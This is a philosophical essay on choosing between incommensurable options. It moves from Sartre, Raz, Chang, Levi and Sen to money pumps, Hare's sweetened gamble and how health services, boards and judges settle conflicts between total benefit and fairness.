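Sartre denied that such a choice is capricious. The student can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing means staying with his mother, and he is fully responsible for what he does. Sartre compared him to a painter, whose work nobody calls irresponsible just because there was no rule in advance for what she ought to paint. Sartre also held that whoever chooses for himself chooses for all mankind, because his choice expresses a view of how people ought to live.

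That last claim is hard to reconcile with the example. If no doctrine favours either option, a second student in the same position could leave while the first stayed, and neither would have to think the other wrong.

Sartre also argued, much more broadly, that no values exist before people choose them. Charles Taylor objected that this would make the student's problem disappear. The student is torn because his mother's need and the war already have a claim on him. If those claims came from his own choice, he could end the dilemma by withdrawing one of them. Taylor's objection seems right. The example is good evidence that values can fail to settle a decision, as Weber also thought, but it is not good evidence that people invent values.

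In *Conflict and Social Agency*, Isaac Levi (1982) rejects Sartre's claims that to choose something is to affirm its value and that we can never choose the worse. Levi argues that the student can join the Free French without believing that this is best, all things considered. The student has to act, but he can go on regarding the conflict as unresolved. Similarly, the council can build B without declaring that beauty matters more than truth. It doesn't believe that, and having declared it could embarrass the council when it commissions the next memorial.

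### Judgment, will and commitment

Thomas Nagel found arbitrariness more troubling. In *The Fragmentation of Value*, he accepted that when two options are evenly balanced, it doesn't matter which we take. But when there are powerful reasons for each option and neither set outweighs the other, he thought an arbitrary choice lacks reasons where they are needed. Whatever we do, we act against strong reasons that we can't claim are outweighed.

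Nagel, like Aristotle, believed that people can sometimes judge well even when they can't fully justify their judgment. Someone who has taken the argument as far as it will go may still be able to decide rationally, without being able to prove that she is right.

It is unclear what such judgment responds to. If an experienced juror can see that B is right for this square, then B is better and the designs were not incommensurable. If neither design is better, her experience can't reveal a better one, and her judgment can't make one better. Nagel's idea is most useful when one option is better and a wise person can tell but can't fully explain why. The council should therefore try judgment first, because it may find that one design is better.

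Joseph Raz saw nothing wrong in these cases. He thought that reasons often make several options eligible and that the will chooses among them. In his example, a would-be musician has good reasons both to play the clarinet and to practise law, so either career is a rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general idea that such choices let us exercise our will instead of merely responding to reasons like automatons.

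Whether Raz is right depends on what kind of explanation a choice needs. The council can explain why it built B by describing B's merits, but it can't explain why it built B rather than A. Raz thinks the first explanation is enough, while Donald Regan, who defended full comparability, would require the second.

Regan's demand fits the piano competition well. In Chang's example, the judge tries to defend giving Anastice the prize by praising her delightful phrasing, but this doesn't answer Beatrice, whose phrasing may have been even more delightful. The demand fits a career choice less well, because no rival has a right to a fair comparison. The memorial's designers do have that right, so the council owes them an account of how it compared their work, but it shouldn't invent a ranking to satisfy them.

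### Picking and opting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons, from picking, which is deciding when strictly indifferent, as a shopper does when facing a row of identical soup cans. If one of the cans were a penny cheaper, the shopper would take it. A penny off the price of B wouldn't settle the memorial competition, so the council isn't picking in this narrow sense, though one might say more loosely that its will simply picks. The council also gives up something by taking B, whereas the shopper gives up nothing by leaving the other cans.

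Someone who tosses a coin to decide need not be indifferent between the options. Halevy and colleagues traced deliberate randomisation in their experiment to hedging and incomplete preferences as well as indifference.

Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that rational choice theory leaves no room for choices that are difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only possible difficulty is working out the answer. In *Opting*, she adds that the standard theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. She uses "opting" for big decisions that transform the person who makes them.

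The student's choice is of this kind. After two years as a soldier, he may care about things that mean little to him now. If he is then glad that he left, this will be only weak evidence that he chose rightly, because he might have been just as glad if he had stayed. The council's decision is important, but it is unlikely to change what the councillors care about.

### Whether commitment can create a reason

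Chang thinks that the will can create reasons as well as select between options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes these will-based reasons from given reasons, which come from facts such as B's beauty. When the given reasons leave A and B on a par, the council can create a new reason to build B by committing itself to it.

An obvious objection is that people could then will any reason into being. A council could commit itself to a gold statue of the mayor and cite its own commitment as the reason. Chang can answer this version of the objection, because she thinks will-based reasons apply only when given reasons can no longer guide us, and plenty of given reasons count against the statue. Likewise, the council can't make A preferable to D by committing itself to A, because D is just as truthful and slightly more beautiful.

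The objection is harder to answer when the options really are on a par. Before it commits itself, the council has no more reason to commit to B than to A, so the commitment is as arbitrary as the choice it was supposed to support. It is then unclear how the commitment can create a decisive reason. Chang could point out that promises create reasons in a similar way. A man may have no decisive reason to promise his Saturday to one neighbour rather than another, but once he has promised, he has a reason to turn up. However, the neighbour can hold him to his promise, while the council can release itself from a private commitment. Koons's doubt about commitments we may revoke whenever we like therefore applies here too.

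Chang's account therefore seems better at explaining why people should stick to a choice than how they can make it without arbitrariness.

A simpler option is sometimes to change the question. Chang describes someone choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a Bach concert on wine glasses. She wants the more enjoyable evening but doesn't know whether she will like the concert, so she decides by novelty instead. A council that can't say which design is the better memorial could ask which will survive more winters. It should admit that it has changed the question, and it must be entitled to ask the new one. The judge of the piano competition, for example, isn't entitled to award the prize for elegance instead.

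### Which options stay eligible

If the will may select among eligible options, we need to know which options are eligible. Under one traditional rule, optimisation, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. A and B both fail this test, since neither is at least as good as the other. If they were the only designs, the council could not justify choosing either under this rule.

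In *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes the optimal from the maximal. An option is maximal if no available alternative is better, and Sen thinks this is enough to justify choosing it. He illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't rank them. Neither haystack is optimal, but both are better than starving. A council that leaves the square empty for thirty years because it can't rank A and B makes the same mistake, since either would be better than an empty square.

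Some philosophers are more permissive than Sen and say an option only has to be good enough. They think settling for a moderate amount of a good can show a virtue. But this rule would let the council build A when it could have D at the same cost, and it is hard to see what virtue that would show.

Levi is stricter than Sen. For Levi, a rational act need not be optimal, but it must be "admissible", which requires it to be best on at least one permissible ordering of the options.

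Sen's and Levi's rules disagree about C, the mixture. If reasonable jurors may again give truth any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, Sen's rule permits C because neither A nor B beats it at every weight. Levi's rule excludes it because at least one of them beats it at each weight, so C is never best.

| Designs available | Sen admits | Levi admits |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A and C | A and C |
| B and C | B and C | B and C |
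| A, B and C | A, B and C | A and B |
| A, B and a stronger mixture (6 for truth, 6 for beauty) | All three | All three |
| B, C and D | B and D | B and D |

Levi's rule may look inconsistent, because C is admissible against A alone and against B alone but not against both, even though neither is better than C. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi accepts that we can't always judge options by comparing them two at a time. For example, both mixtures are unranked against A and against B, so comparing them with A and B one at a time doesn't distinguish them. But the stronger mixture is best at weights in the middle of the range, while C isn't best at any weights.

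### What the two rules mean for compromise

The council may build C under Sen's rule, and a critic can't name a design it should have built instead. But Levi's rule forbids building C, because every permissible way of weighing truth against beauty ranks some other design above C, even though the jurors disagree about which one.

Sen's protection of C also depends on which other options are available. C is worse than D at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so if D is available, Sen excludes C too. Sen also excludes C if the council may toss a coin between A and B, provided that its marks can be meaningfully averaged, because the toss then beats C at every weight.

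But Levi's verdict depends on which orderings are permissible. C can't come first if the jury adds weighted marks, but it comes first among A, B and C if the jury multiplies the marks. Someone who wants to build C should therefore argue that a good memorial needs a balance of truth and beauty, and that multiplying the marks is a reasonable way to allow for this. Saying that C lies between the other two isn't enough.

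The stronger mixture can lose if each side insists on an exact weight. Suppose the historians give truth a weight of exactly 0.6 and the sculptors give it exactly 0.4. The stronger mixture scores 6 either way, but A scores 6.2 for the historians and B scores 6.2 for the sculptors, so the mixture is everybody's second choice. It wins only if the council also permits weights in between, such as 0.5. Levi treated averages of permissible evaluations as permissible, so he could accept a compromise that neither side thinks best, as long as it is best on some intermediate view.

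Both rules judge the designs by truth and beauty. If the jurors also care about respecting each other or ending a long dispute, those further reasons might justify choosing C even if its marks do not.

### Levi on choosing among what remains

When several options are admissible, Levi suggests a further test, such as comparing their worst outcomes. He illustrates this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn contains 100 balls, of which 1 is red, 89 are white and 10 are blue. A person makes two separate choices, and each option pays according to the color of the ball drawn.

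| Option | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
| Second choice, likelier prize | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice, bigger prize | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

Allais reported that prudent people usually take the safe option in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. Yet the two choices differ only in what a white ball pays, and within each choice both options pay the same for white. So someone who prefers the safe option in the first choice should prefer the likelier prize in the second.

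Levi suggests that these people may have no settled preference in either case. Both choices depend on whether going from nothing to one million is worth more than ten times as much as going from one million to five million. A person who can't answer that may compare the worst outcomes instead. In the first choice, she takes the safe option because it guarantees a million, while the risky one may pay nothing. In the second, both options may pay nothing, so she compares the next-worst outcomes and takes five million over one million. Both choices are sensible, even though she hasn't resolved the underlying conflict.

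This test can't decide between A and B for the memorial, because both can fall to 4.8. C's lowest score is 5, but Levi compares worst outcomes only among options that are already admissible, so C remains excluded. A cautious council might disagree with him about applying the tests in that order.

Levi thought this applied to groups as well as individuals. The economist James Buchanan had objected that a group's values can't coherently depend on those of its members. Levi replied that a government can aim at its citizens' welfare, just as a person can aim at other people's. He also thought Kenneth Arrow was wrong to require a society to settle on a single ranking before it chooses. If the council may choose before resolving its conflict, it doesn't need the complete ranking that Arrow's theorem makes hard to obtain. But Levi still found the theorem troubling, because its other conditions would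 prevent a society from ever resolving such conflicts.

### Repeated choices

Being free to take any eligible option can cause trouble when the choice is repeated. Suppose Raz's musician turns down a legal career and later gets several chances to switch. The careers she takes at steps 2 and 3 are each slightly worse than an earlier option of the same kind, and at step 4 she can pay to return to her original musical career.

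| Step | She gives up | She takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A legal career | A musical career | Neither is better |
| 2 | The musical career | A slightly worse legal career | Worse than the legal career she turned down |
| 3 | The worse legal career | A slightly worse musical career | Worse than the musical career she gave up |
| 4 | The worse musical career and a small fee | The original musical career | Back where she was after step 1, without the fee |

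Each of the first three steps seems permissible, because neither career is better than the other. The last step also seems justified, because the original musical career is better than the one she has. But she has paid to end up where she started, and she could repeat the steps until she ran out of money. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the reasons for each career count against constant switching. A person who keeps switching never really pursues either career, because both depend on years of engagement. Once she has chosen music, she may also come to appreciate it more, so that a similar legal career no longer has the same appeal. This argument is convincing for careers but less so for a swap between two holiday vouchers, which requires no long effort.

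John Broome doubts that choosing always changes the value of the options. He argues that someone who chooses music over law has also chosen music over any worse legal career, so when the worse legal career comes up at step 2, she has already decided against it. She may still change her mind, but then she has to repudiate her earlier decision. Broome thinks that if she endorses both decisions at once, she is in a puzzling condition.

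Broome's reply explains what is wrong with the sequence without assuming that music has become better for her. But it doesn't protect her from losing money, because she could sincerely repudiate her previous decision at every step. Broome accepts this, and doesn't think it is always irrational to end up worse off than one could have been. That seems right for a person who has really changed her mind once, but if she did it every month, we would doubt that she had made up her mind at all.

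Chang answers that the musician can create a reason to stay by committing herself at step 1, which would stop the cycle at the first switch. But a person who drifted into music without committing herself would have no such reason and could still go round the cycle.

A modest alternative is never to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down or given up. This rule blocks steps 2 and 3 using only rankings the musician already accepts. It can seem strange, though, that her past affects what she may do now. If two people have the same two offers today, the rule might forbid one of them to accept an offer the other may take. This difference is easier to accept if we judge whole plans instead of single steps, since only one of them would be completing a plan that leaves her worse off than another she could have followed.

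*Why Not Subagents* discusses a "Caprice Rule" for agents with incomplete preferences. The rule lets an agent choose at random between options it can't rank, while still reliably preferring an improved version of an option to the original. The agent avoids losing sequences of trades only if it considers more than the next trade.

These sequences are therefore only weak evidence that all preferences must be complete. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences prefers each new option to the last and will pay for every exchange. The musician merely doesn't object to some of the exchanges, so she can refuse them without acting against any preference.

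The council could use the modest rule before building starts. After approving A in March, it might switch to B in June. But in September it shouldn't accept a version of A with fewer letters unless it has learned something new about the designs.

### Hare's sweetened gamble

A further problem arises when people don't know which option they will get. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between A and B, and still has none when one of them is slightly improved, to A+ or B+. In Doody's version, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, A is a skiing holiday and B is a beach holiday. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher to put in which of two closed boxes. One box, X, also contains $20.

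| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ (skiing and $20) | B+ (beach and $20) |
| Y | B (beach) | A (skiing) |

Taking X seems the obvious choice, because both boxes offer an even chance of each holiday and only X adds $20. Doody reports Hare's argument that anything the chooser can say in favour of Y applies equally to X, and the money is another reason to take X.

But suppose she could look inside. If the coin landed heads, she would compare skiing and $20 with the beach. If it landed tails, she would compare the beach and $20 with skiing. She would have no preference in either case, so she knows that, however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer what is in X to what is in Y. Miriam Schoenfield argues that a rule requiring her to take X would demand something beyond getting things of value, which is what she cares about.

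Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt in advance the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose someone can choose between two gambles, one that gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another that gives the reverse. She will prefer one of them once she knows how the coin landed, but she should be indifferent beforehand. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet it may be rational to refuse both.

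They also think that a person who cares about outcomes should care about what makes them good, not only how they rank overall. X and Y offer the same chance of snow and the same chance of a quiet week by the sea, but X is better financially.

A defender of Y could ignore any result of the toss for which she has no preference between the outcomes, and let the other results decide. But Francis and Gustafsson construct three gambles on three equally likely states, using only A, A+ and B, for which this method ranks the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first.

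Their main argument for X uses a further outcome that is plainly worse than both holidays, such as no holiday at all. Consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing | Beach | No holiday |
| 2 | No holiday | Beach | Skiing |
| 3 | Beach | No holiday | Skiing |
| 4 | Beach | Skiing | No holiday |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping a holiday with no holiday between two equally likely states. Any holiday is clearly better than none, so incommensurability doesn't affect these swaps, and she should be indifferent to each of them. She should therefore be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give no holiday in state 3, so they differ only in whether skiing comes in state 1 and the beach in state 2, or the other way round. So she should also be indifferent to swapping skiing and the beach between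 equally likely states.

Without the $20 in X, the boxes would differ only by such a swap, so she should be indifferent between them. Adding the $20 improves X however the coin landed, so she should prefer X to Y.

The argument assumes that indifference carries over from one gamble to the next, that we can ignore a state in which two gambles pay the same, and that when outcomes are fully comparable, only their chances matter. Someone could reject one of these assumptions, but she would lose much of our ordinary reasoning about risk. Doody observes that defenders of Y think it matters which outcomes would occur in the same state, because this affects what a person can know about how her options actually compare. Philosophers haven't settled this disagreement. The case for X still seems stronger, since a person who takes Y gives up $20 and can't name anything she gets in return.

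If so, our freedom to choose between options we can't rank has limits. When she can see both options, she may take either skiing with $20 or the beach alone, but she may not choose freely between X and Y.

This also helps explain how a coin toss between A and B, the memorial designs, could be better than C when neither design is better than C on its own. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday with an even chance of two other packages, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, should prefer the certain package. She may do so even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the other packages on its own. In the memorial case, the gamble has the better average. If the jury's marks can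 be meaningfully averaged, the council should prefer the toss to C, although on Sen's rule it may build C when A and B are the only alternatives.

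## Choosing values on behalf of other people

A person who can't rank a career in music against one in law may decide by committing herself to music. If she later misses the law, the loss is mostly her own. But if a health minister who can't rank two treatments commits himself to the one he finds more inspiring, the patients who needed the other will lose years of life, and his commitment gives them no reason to accept that loss.

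The line between private and public choices isn't sharp. Sartre's student was choosing for himself, yet his mother would have borne much of the loss if he had left for England. A trustee who manages money for two orphans isn't a public official, but she can't use their futures to express her own ideals. If she has to choose between a tutor for the child who is struggling and a music school for the one who is gifted, her own love of music shouldn't decide the matter.

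Boot accepts that in private life it is often enough to choose an option that is no worse than the others. He thinks public decisions about health or justice need more, because the people who lose out can ask why the official didn't choose their option. She can't answer by citing her own convictions, which come largely from her upbringing, education and culture.

### The ethical deficit

Boot says a decision has an "ethical deficit" when the reasons for it don't outweigh the reasons for the alternative, which leaves it only partly justified. If two claims of justice conflict, such as need and desert, Boot thinks an official will wrong at least one party whatever she does. If justice conflicts with another value, such as economic growth, choosing justice leaves a loss of growth that nothing makes up for, while choosing growth leaves a moral deficit because the result is less just than it could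 have been.

Suppose the health service in Boot's example treats the 500 seriously ill patients and leaves out the 500 with the milder form, who would have gained twice as much. If neither policy is better, it is unclear what an untreated patient can complain about. She can't say that the service should have treated her group instead, because her group's claim isn't stronger. She can truthfully say that nobody has shown her claim to be weaker, but the other patients could have said the same if they had lost, so her complaint doesn't establish what the service should have done. An untreated patient would have a much better complaint if the minister's sister was in the treated group, but that complaint is about favouritism, which a fair procedure can prevent.

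Suppose two patients are equally ill, would benefit equally and need the only ventilator. No reason favours either, yet a hospital that draws lots doesn't seem to wrong the loser. Boot thinks equal options differ from incommensurable ones because it doesn't matter which we take, as when we choose between two types of cheese. But it matters enormously to both patients who gets the ventilator. The choice of cheese is easy because little is at stake. If the loser isn't wronged when the claims are equal, it is hard to see why she must be wronged when they are incommensurable.

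Boot therefore seems to go too far when he says that either decision wrongs somebody. But he is right that the service still owes the untreated patient something, because she had a legitimate claim that no other claim defeated. This gives the service a reason to offer her what it still can, such as pain relief, and to consider her group first if the budget grows.

### Total benefit against fair chances

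In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, the philosopher Norman Daniels imagines two women who need the same heart transplant. Alice and Betty are the same age and have waited equally long, and each will die in a week without it. With the transplant, Alice will live two years and Betty twenty. Giving the heart to Betty produces the best outcome, but Alice can reply that two years is a significant benefit, and ask why she should give up her only chance because somebody else would live longer. She wants a lottery with equal chances.

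Dan Brock proposed giving each patient a chance in proportion to her benefit. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule | Alice's chance | Betty's chance | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 50% | 11 |
| Proportional lottery | 9% | 91% | 18.4 |

The proportional lottery gives Alice some chance and sacrifices only 1.6 years on average, compared with nine for the equal lottery. The women share the chance of getting the heart, but one of them still dies. It is also unclear why the chances should be proportional to the years. If they were proportional to the square roots of the years, Alice's chance would be 24 per cent. Daniels thinks such weights are less arbitrary if people agree on them after discussion than if someone claims to have derived them from our moral intuitions.

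A health service also has to decide how to add up benefits. In 1990 a commission in Oregon published a list of treatments ranked by cost and benefit, in which capping a tooth came above removing an appendix. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, and for that money dentists could cap many teeth, whose small benefits together counted for more than saving one life. Frances Kamm argues that some benefits are too minor to count against a life at all, though others may count. Since nobody has to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, saving enough arms might outweigh saving one life. Daniels finds this view plausible but doubts that it settles many real cases.

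### How much informed people disagree

Erik Nord developed the person trade-off, a method that asks people how many health outcomes of one kind are worth as much to society as a given number of another kind. In his 1993 survey, the highest weight respondents gave to a healthy year for the sickest patients was 70 times the lowest. If the lowest weight was 1, one respondent valued a healthy year the same whoever received it, and another would have given up 70 healthy years for other patients to gain one for the sickest.

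Daniels thinks Nord asks the right question but has doubts about the answers. The samples were small, and people gave higher numbers when the researcher began with a higher number. Some of the variation in answers probably reflects real moral disagreement, though, since answers in Norway differed by political party.

Boot also cites *Limits to Health Care*, a 1997 article by Daniels and James Sabin, for evidence that medical students weigh these values very differently. Daniels himself describes informal polls of students and health professionals, which are weaker evidence than a formal survey. In these polls, a very small minority always wanted the greatest total benefit and another always put the worst-off first. Most people fell in between and varied considerably in how much total benefit they would sacrifice to help the worst-off.

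Newer studies have used more formal methods. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* (Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim, 2014) surveyed 96 first-year medical and dental students in Norway. The students considered five groups of people who could expect between 10 and 70 healthy years over their whole lives. For each of the other groups, they said how many extra healthy years would matter as much as ten extra for the group expecting 70. The median answer valued an extra year for the group expecting 10 at 3.3 times as much as one for the group expecting 70.

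The students disagreed about whom to favour, which that median does not show. When they simply ranked the groups, 52 per cent gave groups higher priority the fewer healthy years they had, but 20 per cent put the second-worst-off group first. One in five also changed their ranking pattern between the start and end of the questionnaire.

In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) asked Americans seven times to choose between two health programmes. Programme A always gave the richest fifth of the population seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three. Programme B always gave the richest fifth three more, and gave the poorest fifth eight in the first question and one fewer in each later question.

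| What the person's answers implied | Share of 440 people |
|---|---|
| Favour the richest, even if total health is lower | 32.7% |
| Choose whatever gives the most health in total | 1.4% |
| Give extra weight to the poorest | 20.7% |
| Consider only how much the poorest gain | 4.3% |
| Narrow the gap even if the poorest gain nothing by it | 40.9% |

The median person counted a gain to the poorest six to seven times as heavily as a gain to the richest. However, 132 people chose A all seven times and 154 chose B all seven times, together 65 per cent of the sample. Some may hold extreme views, but anyone who clicked the same button throughout would have produced the same pattern.

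Professional knowledge doesn't consistently lead people to favour either equity or utility. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports an Australian study in which the public mostly ranked principles of equity highest, while transplant professionals preferred principles of utility. But a study of screening tests summarised by Stanford Health Care found that practising physicians were more egalitarian than junior doctors, and that medical students were the most utilitarian.

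Estimates of inequality aversion differ partly because studies use different methods. According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, some experiments find almost no aversion to unequal incomes, while surveys that ask people to compare whole distributions find considerably more.

As with Nord's survey, differences between people's answers don't show that total benefit and fairness are incommensurable, since each person may have an exact rate for trading one against the other. Incommensurability would appear in one person's answers, as a range of cases where she can't rank the options even after a sizable improvement to one of them.

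The surveys are badly designed for finding such a range. Ottersen and colleagues required every student to give an exact number. Shimamoto and colleagues let people answer "equally good" but not "I can't rank them". Their main analysis also left out 525 of the 965 respondents as inconsistent, including anyone who answered "equally good" to two or three questions in a row. Someone with a wide range of unranked options might well answer that way. A better study would let people say they can't rank the programmes, and would then improve one of them step by step.

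An official can't wait for that study. She has to choose for people who disagree about how much of one value to give up for another, whether or not one of them is right.

### Ways of authorising a choice

The simplest instruction would be to serve **a single supreme value**, for instance by producing as many healthy years as possible. Officials would find it hard to hide favouritism, and a healthy year would count the same whoever received it. But patients like Alice would lose every time, and tooth capping could again come before appendectomies. Rawls's objection to such reasoning was that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for her loss. The approach also appears to be very unpopular, as only 1.4 per cent of the American sample consistently chose the most total health.

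A government could instead publish **fixed weights**. Nord, Pinto and colleagues (1999) argued in *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes* for including the severity of illness in the numbers that planners use. The Netherlands has adopted a similar approach, with thresholds of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), depending on severity. We can apply these to Boot's 1,000 patients if we read them as weights of 1, 2.5 and 4. The seriously ill would gain 500 QALYs, which count as 2,000 at the highest weight. The others would gain 1,000 QALYs, which count as 1,000 at the lowest weight but 2,500 at the middle one. The decision therefore depends on which class the milder form of the disease falls into.

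With published weights, a government treats like cases alike, and critics have something definite to attack. The main weakness of these weights is that somebody has to choose them. If the government takes the average from a survey, it uses a figure that many citizens reject, and an average of opposed moral views isn't obviously a fair settlement between them. Daniels would use such figures to inform a decision but not to make it.

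**Majority vote** counts everyone equally. Daniels thinks this is a good way to choose between vanilla and chocolate ice cream for a large group, but moral convictions are different from tastes. A majority can be morally wrong, and it may act on reasons that the minority considers irrelevant. Boot adds that majorities change, so a patient could get treatment one year that an identical patient couldn't get the next.

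Error is less of a worry if people vote only between eligible options, because the majority can't pick the worse one. The greater danger is that the same people keep losing. For example, patients with a rare disease will almost never outvote patients with a common one, however strong their claim.

Daniels and Sabin prefer **deliberation** under four conditions, which they first applied to managed-care organisations, the American health plans that decide which treatments to cover:

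- The organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that managers, doctors and patients can all accept as relevant.
- Patients can appeal, and the organisation can revise its decision in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that it meets the other three conditions.

Over time, the published reasons form something like case law, which people can use to check whether the organisation is consistent. A patient who loses may think the organisation gave her argument too little weight, but she will know that its reasons for deciding against her were relevant.

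However, people can agree that two reasons are relevant and still disagree about which matters more. A review of Leonard Fleck's *Just Caring* describes the same problem. Fleck thinks rationing must respect fair equality of opportunity, but many different ways of rationing meet that requirement. Rid explains in *Justice and procedure* that Daniels turned to a fair process because his theory of justice gives little practical guidance when resources are especially scarce. A fair process may make a decision legitimate, but the decision could still be unfair to Alice.

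A lottery gives each side a chance without implying that anyone has ranked their claims, and nobody can influence the result with a bribe. Boot objects that reason, not randomness, should settle important conflicts of justice. But officials can still use reason to exclude the worse options before holding a lottery. A more serious problem is setting the odds. If one policy would save five patients and another would save five thousand, giving the policies equal chances seems unfair to the larger group. But making the chances proportional to the number of patients saved already gives some weight to total benefit.

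The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a **moral parliament** for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and imaginary delegates bargain over what to do. A hospital board could adapt the idea by giving 60 seats to delegates who favor total benefit and 40 to delegates who favor the worst-off. Suppose the board has to decide about cancer screening and transplants. The total-benefit delegation gives 10 points to getting its way on screening and 2 to getting its way on transplants, while the worst-off delegation gives 2 to screening and 10 to transplants.

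| How the board decides | Total benefit (60 seats) | Worst-off (40 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue | 12 | 0 |
| A draw on each issue, with chances matching seats | 7.2 on average | 4.8 on average |
| Each side gets its way on the issue it cares about more | 10 | 10 |

Under majority vote, the larger delegation wins everything and has no reason to bargain. If a random draw would decide each issue, both delegations do better by making a deal. Each compares only its own points, so they don't need a common measure. Bostrom suggested that the delegates bargain as if a random draw would decide, even though the option with the most votes actually wins.

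Deciding how many seats each side gets is difficult. Someone who thinks that one theory is true, but is unsure which, can base the seats on how probable each theory is. But if total benefit and fairness are both genuine values and neither has a correct weight, there is no correct answer to assign probabilities to. The board could base the seats on how many citizens hold each view, but its parliament would then be similar to an ordinary elected one.

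### Judges without scales

Judges often have less freedom than a hospital board, because they can't invent a third option or postpone the case until the parties agree. James Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, argues that incommensurable values leave judges a range of reasonableness, within which deciding for either side is reasonable but also in a sense arbitrary. Like Boot, he thinks that even a large improvement to one side's case may not make deciding for that side the only correct decision.

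Grant supports this with John Mackie's reply to Dworkin's view that legal cases almost always have a right answer. Mackie asked whether Peter is more like his brother James or his brother John. Peter may resemble James in some ways and John in others, with no objective reason to give either set more weight. One more slight resemblance to James wouldn't settle the question.

Grant's main example is the case of Ms Evans, who had begun fertility treatment with her partner. Doctors then had to remove her ovaries because of pre-cancerous tumours, so the embryos they had frozen were her only chance of giving birth to a child of her own. The couple separated and her partner withdrew his consent, as British law allowed either of them to do until the embryos were implanted. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sedley said a decision balancing their interests "would be practically impossible to justify".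 Both that court and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the law. Most of the European judges thought a clear rule avoided the arbitrariness of weighing such interests case by case, but a minority thought her interest weighed more.

A clear rule makes the result predictable, but doesn't show that the man's interest was stronger. Parliament could have passed an equally clear rule that nobody may withdraw consent once the embryos exist. The actual rule moved the choice from judges to the legislature, which is often a good idea because voters can remove legislators. Grant also asks why courts don't demand clear rules in all the other cases where they claim to balance such interests.

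He argues that the authority of law can sometimes give a judge a conclusive reason to choose one of two incommensurable options. A new law can also create a choice between incommensurable options where there was none before. When the law doesn't settle the choice, a judge's decision may violate the rule of law if that means rule by authority, but not if it means rule by reason.

This account seems better than Boot's, which says that a judge may neither select the claim she likes nor flip a coin. If she may not do either and no claim is stronger, it is hard to see how she can decide. Boot is right that a judge shouldn't follow her own tastes. But she can give her reasons, admit the other side's reasons were undefeated, and decide later cases of the same kind the same way.

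### Whether choosing a procedure only moves the problem

A critic could say that these procedures assume an answer to the question they are meant to settle. A lottery between Alice and Betty favours fair chances, and a points system favours total benefit. If those values are incommensurable, we have no decisive reason to choose one procedure over the other. We would need another procedure to choose between them, and so on without end.

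One reply is that people can agree on a procedure before they know whom it will help. Suppose Alice and Betty choose a rule while they are healthy, and each is equally likely to be the one who would live longer with the heart. Each would gain an average of ten years if the heart went to whoever would gain most, but only 5.5 under an equal lottery. They might therefore both choose the rule that Alice will later resent.

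This reply has limits. Daniels points out that philosophers disagree about whether people in such a position should gamble on averages. A cautious person might prefer the lottery. Some people also know in advance that they will lose. Daniels describes a disease that mostly affects people who already have a disability. Those people can't regard a rule against funding its treatment as a fair gamble.

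It also helps that some procedures are bad by almost any standard. A secret decision by an official who takes bribes serves neither total benefit nor fair chances. More than one procedure remains after excluding these, but a country rarely has to choose from all of them. It usually has a legislature and courts whose authority people already accept, and these can settle how the health service will decide.

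The critic is right that no procedure is neutral, but that doesn't make the result as arbitrary as a minister's whim. A country can choose its procedure openly, before anyone knows most of the cases it will decide, and change it if the same people keep losing.

### Why societies may settle the same conflict differently

If reason permits more than one settlement, Boot is right that two countries can settle the same conflict differently without either making a mistake. One might give strong priority to the sickest patients, while another might give more weight to total benefit. Daniels thinks a Swedish government commission gave the sickest more priority than most other societies would.

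This view differs from relativism because Boot requires every settlement to meet minimal requirements of justice, whereas a relativist might say that whatever a society chooses is right for it. Berlin also set limits. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he wrote that few people today would defend slavery, ritual murder or torture for pleasure or profit, and he thought our first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering. A government can't excuse torturing prisoners by saying that it ranks order above mercy.

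The limits are clear in such cases but less clear in others. If a country funds one treatment because it does more good than another, and mostly disabled people need the treatment it refuses to fund, it may have chosen a permissible balance or it may be discriminating against them. People who agree on the minimal requirements of justice could still disagree about which.

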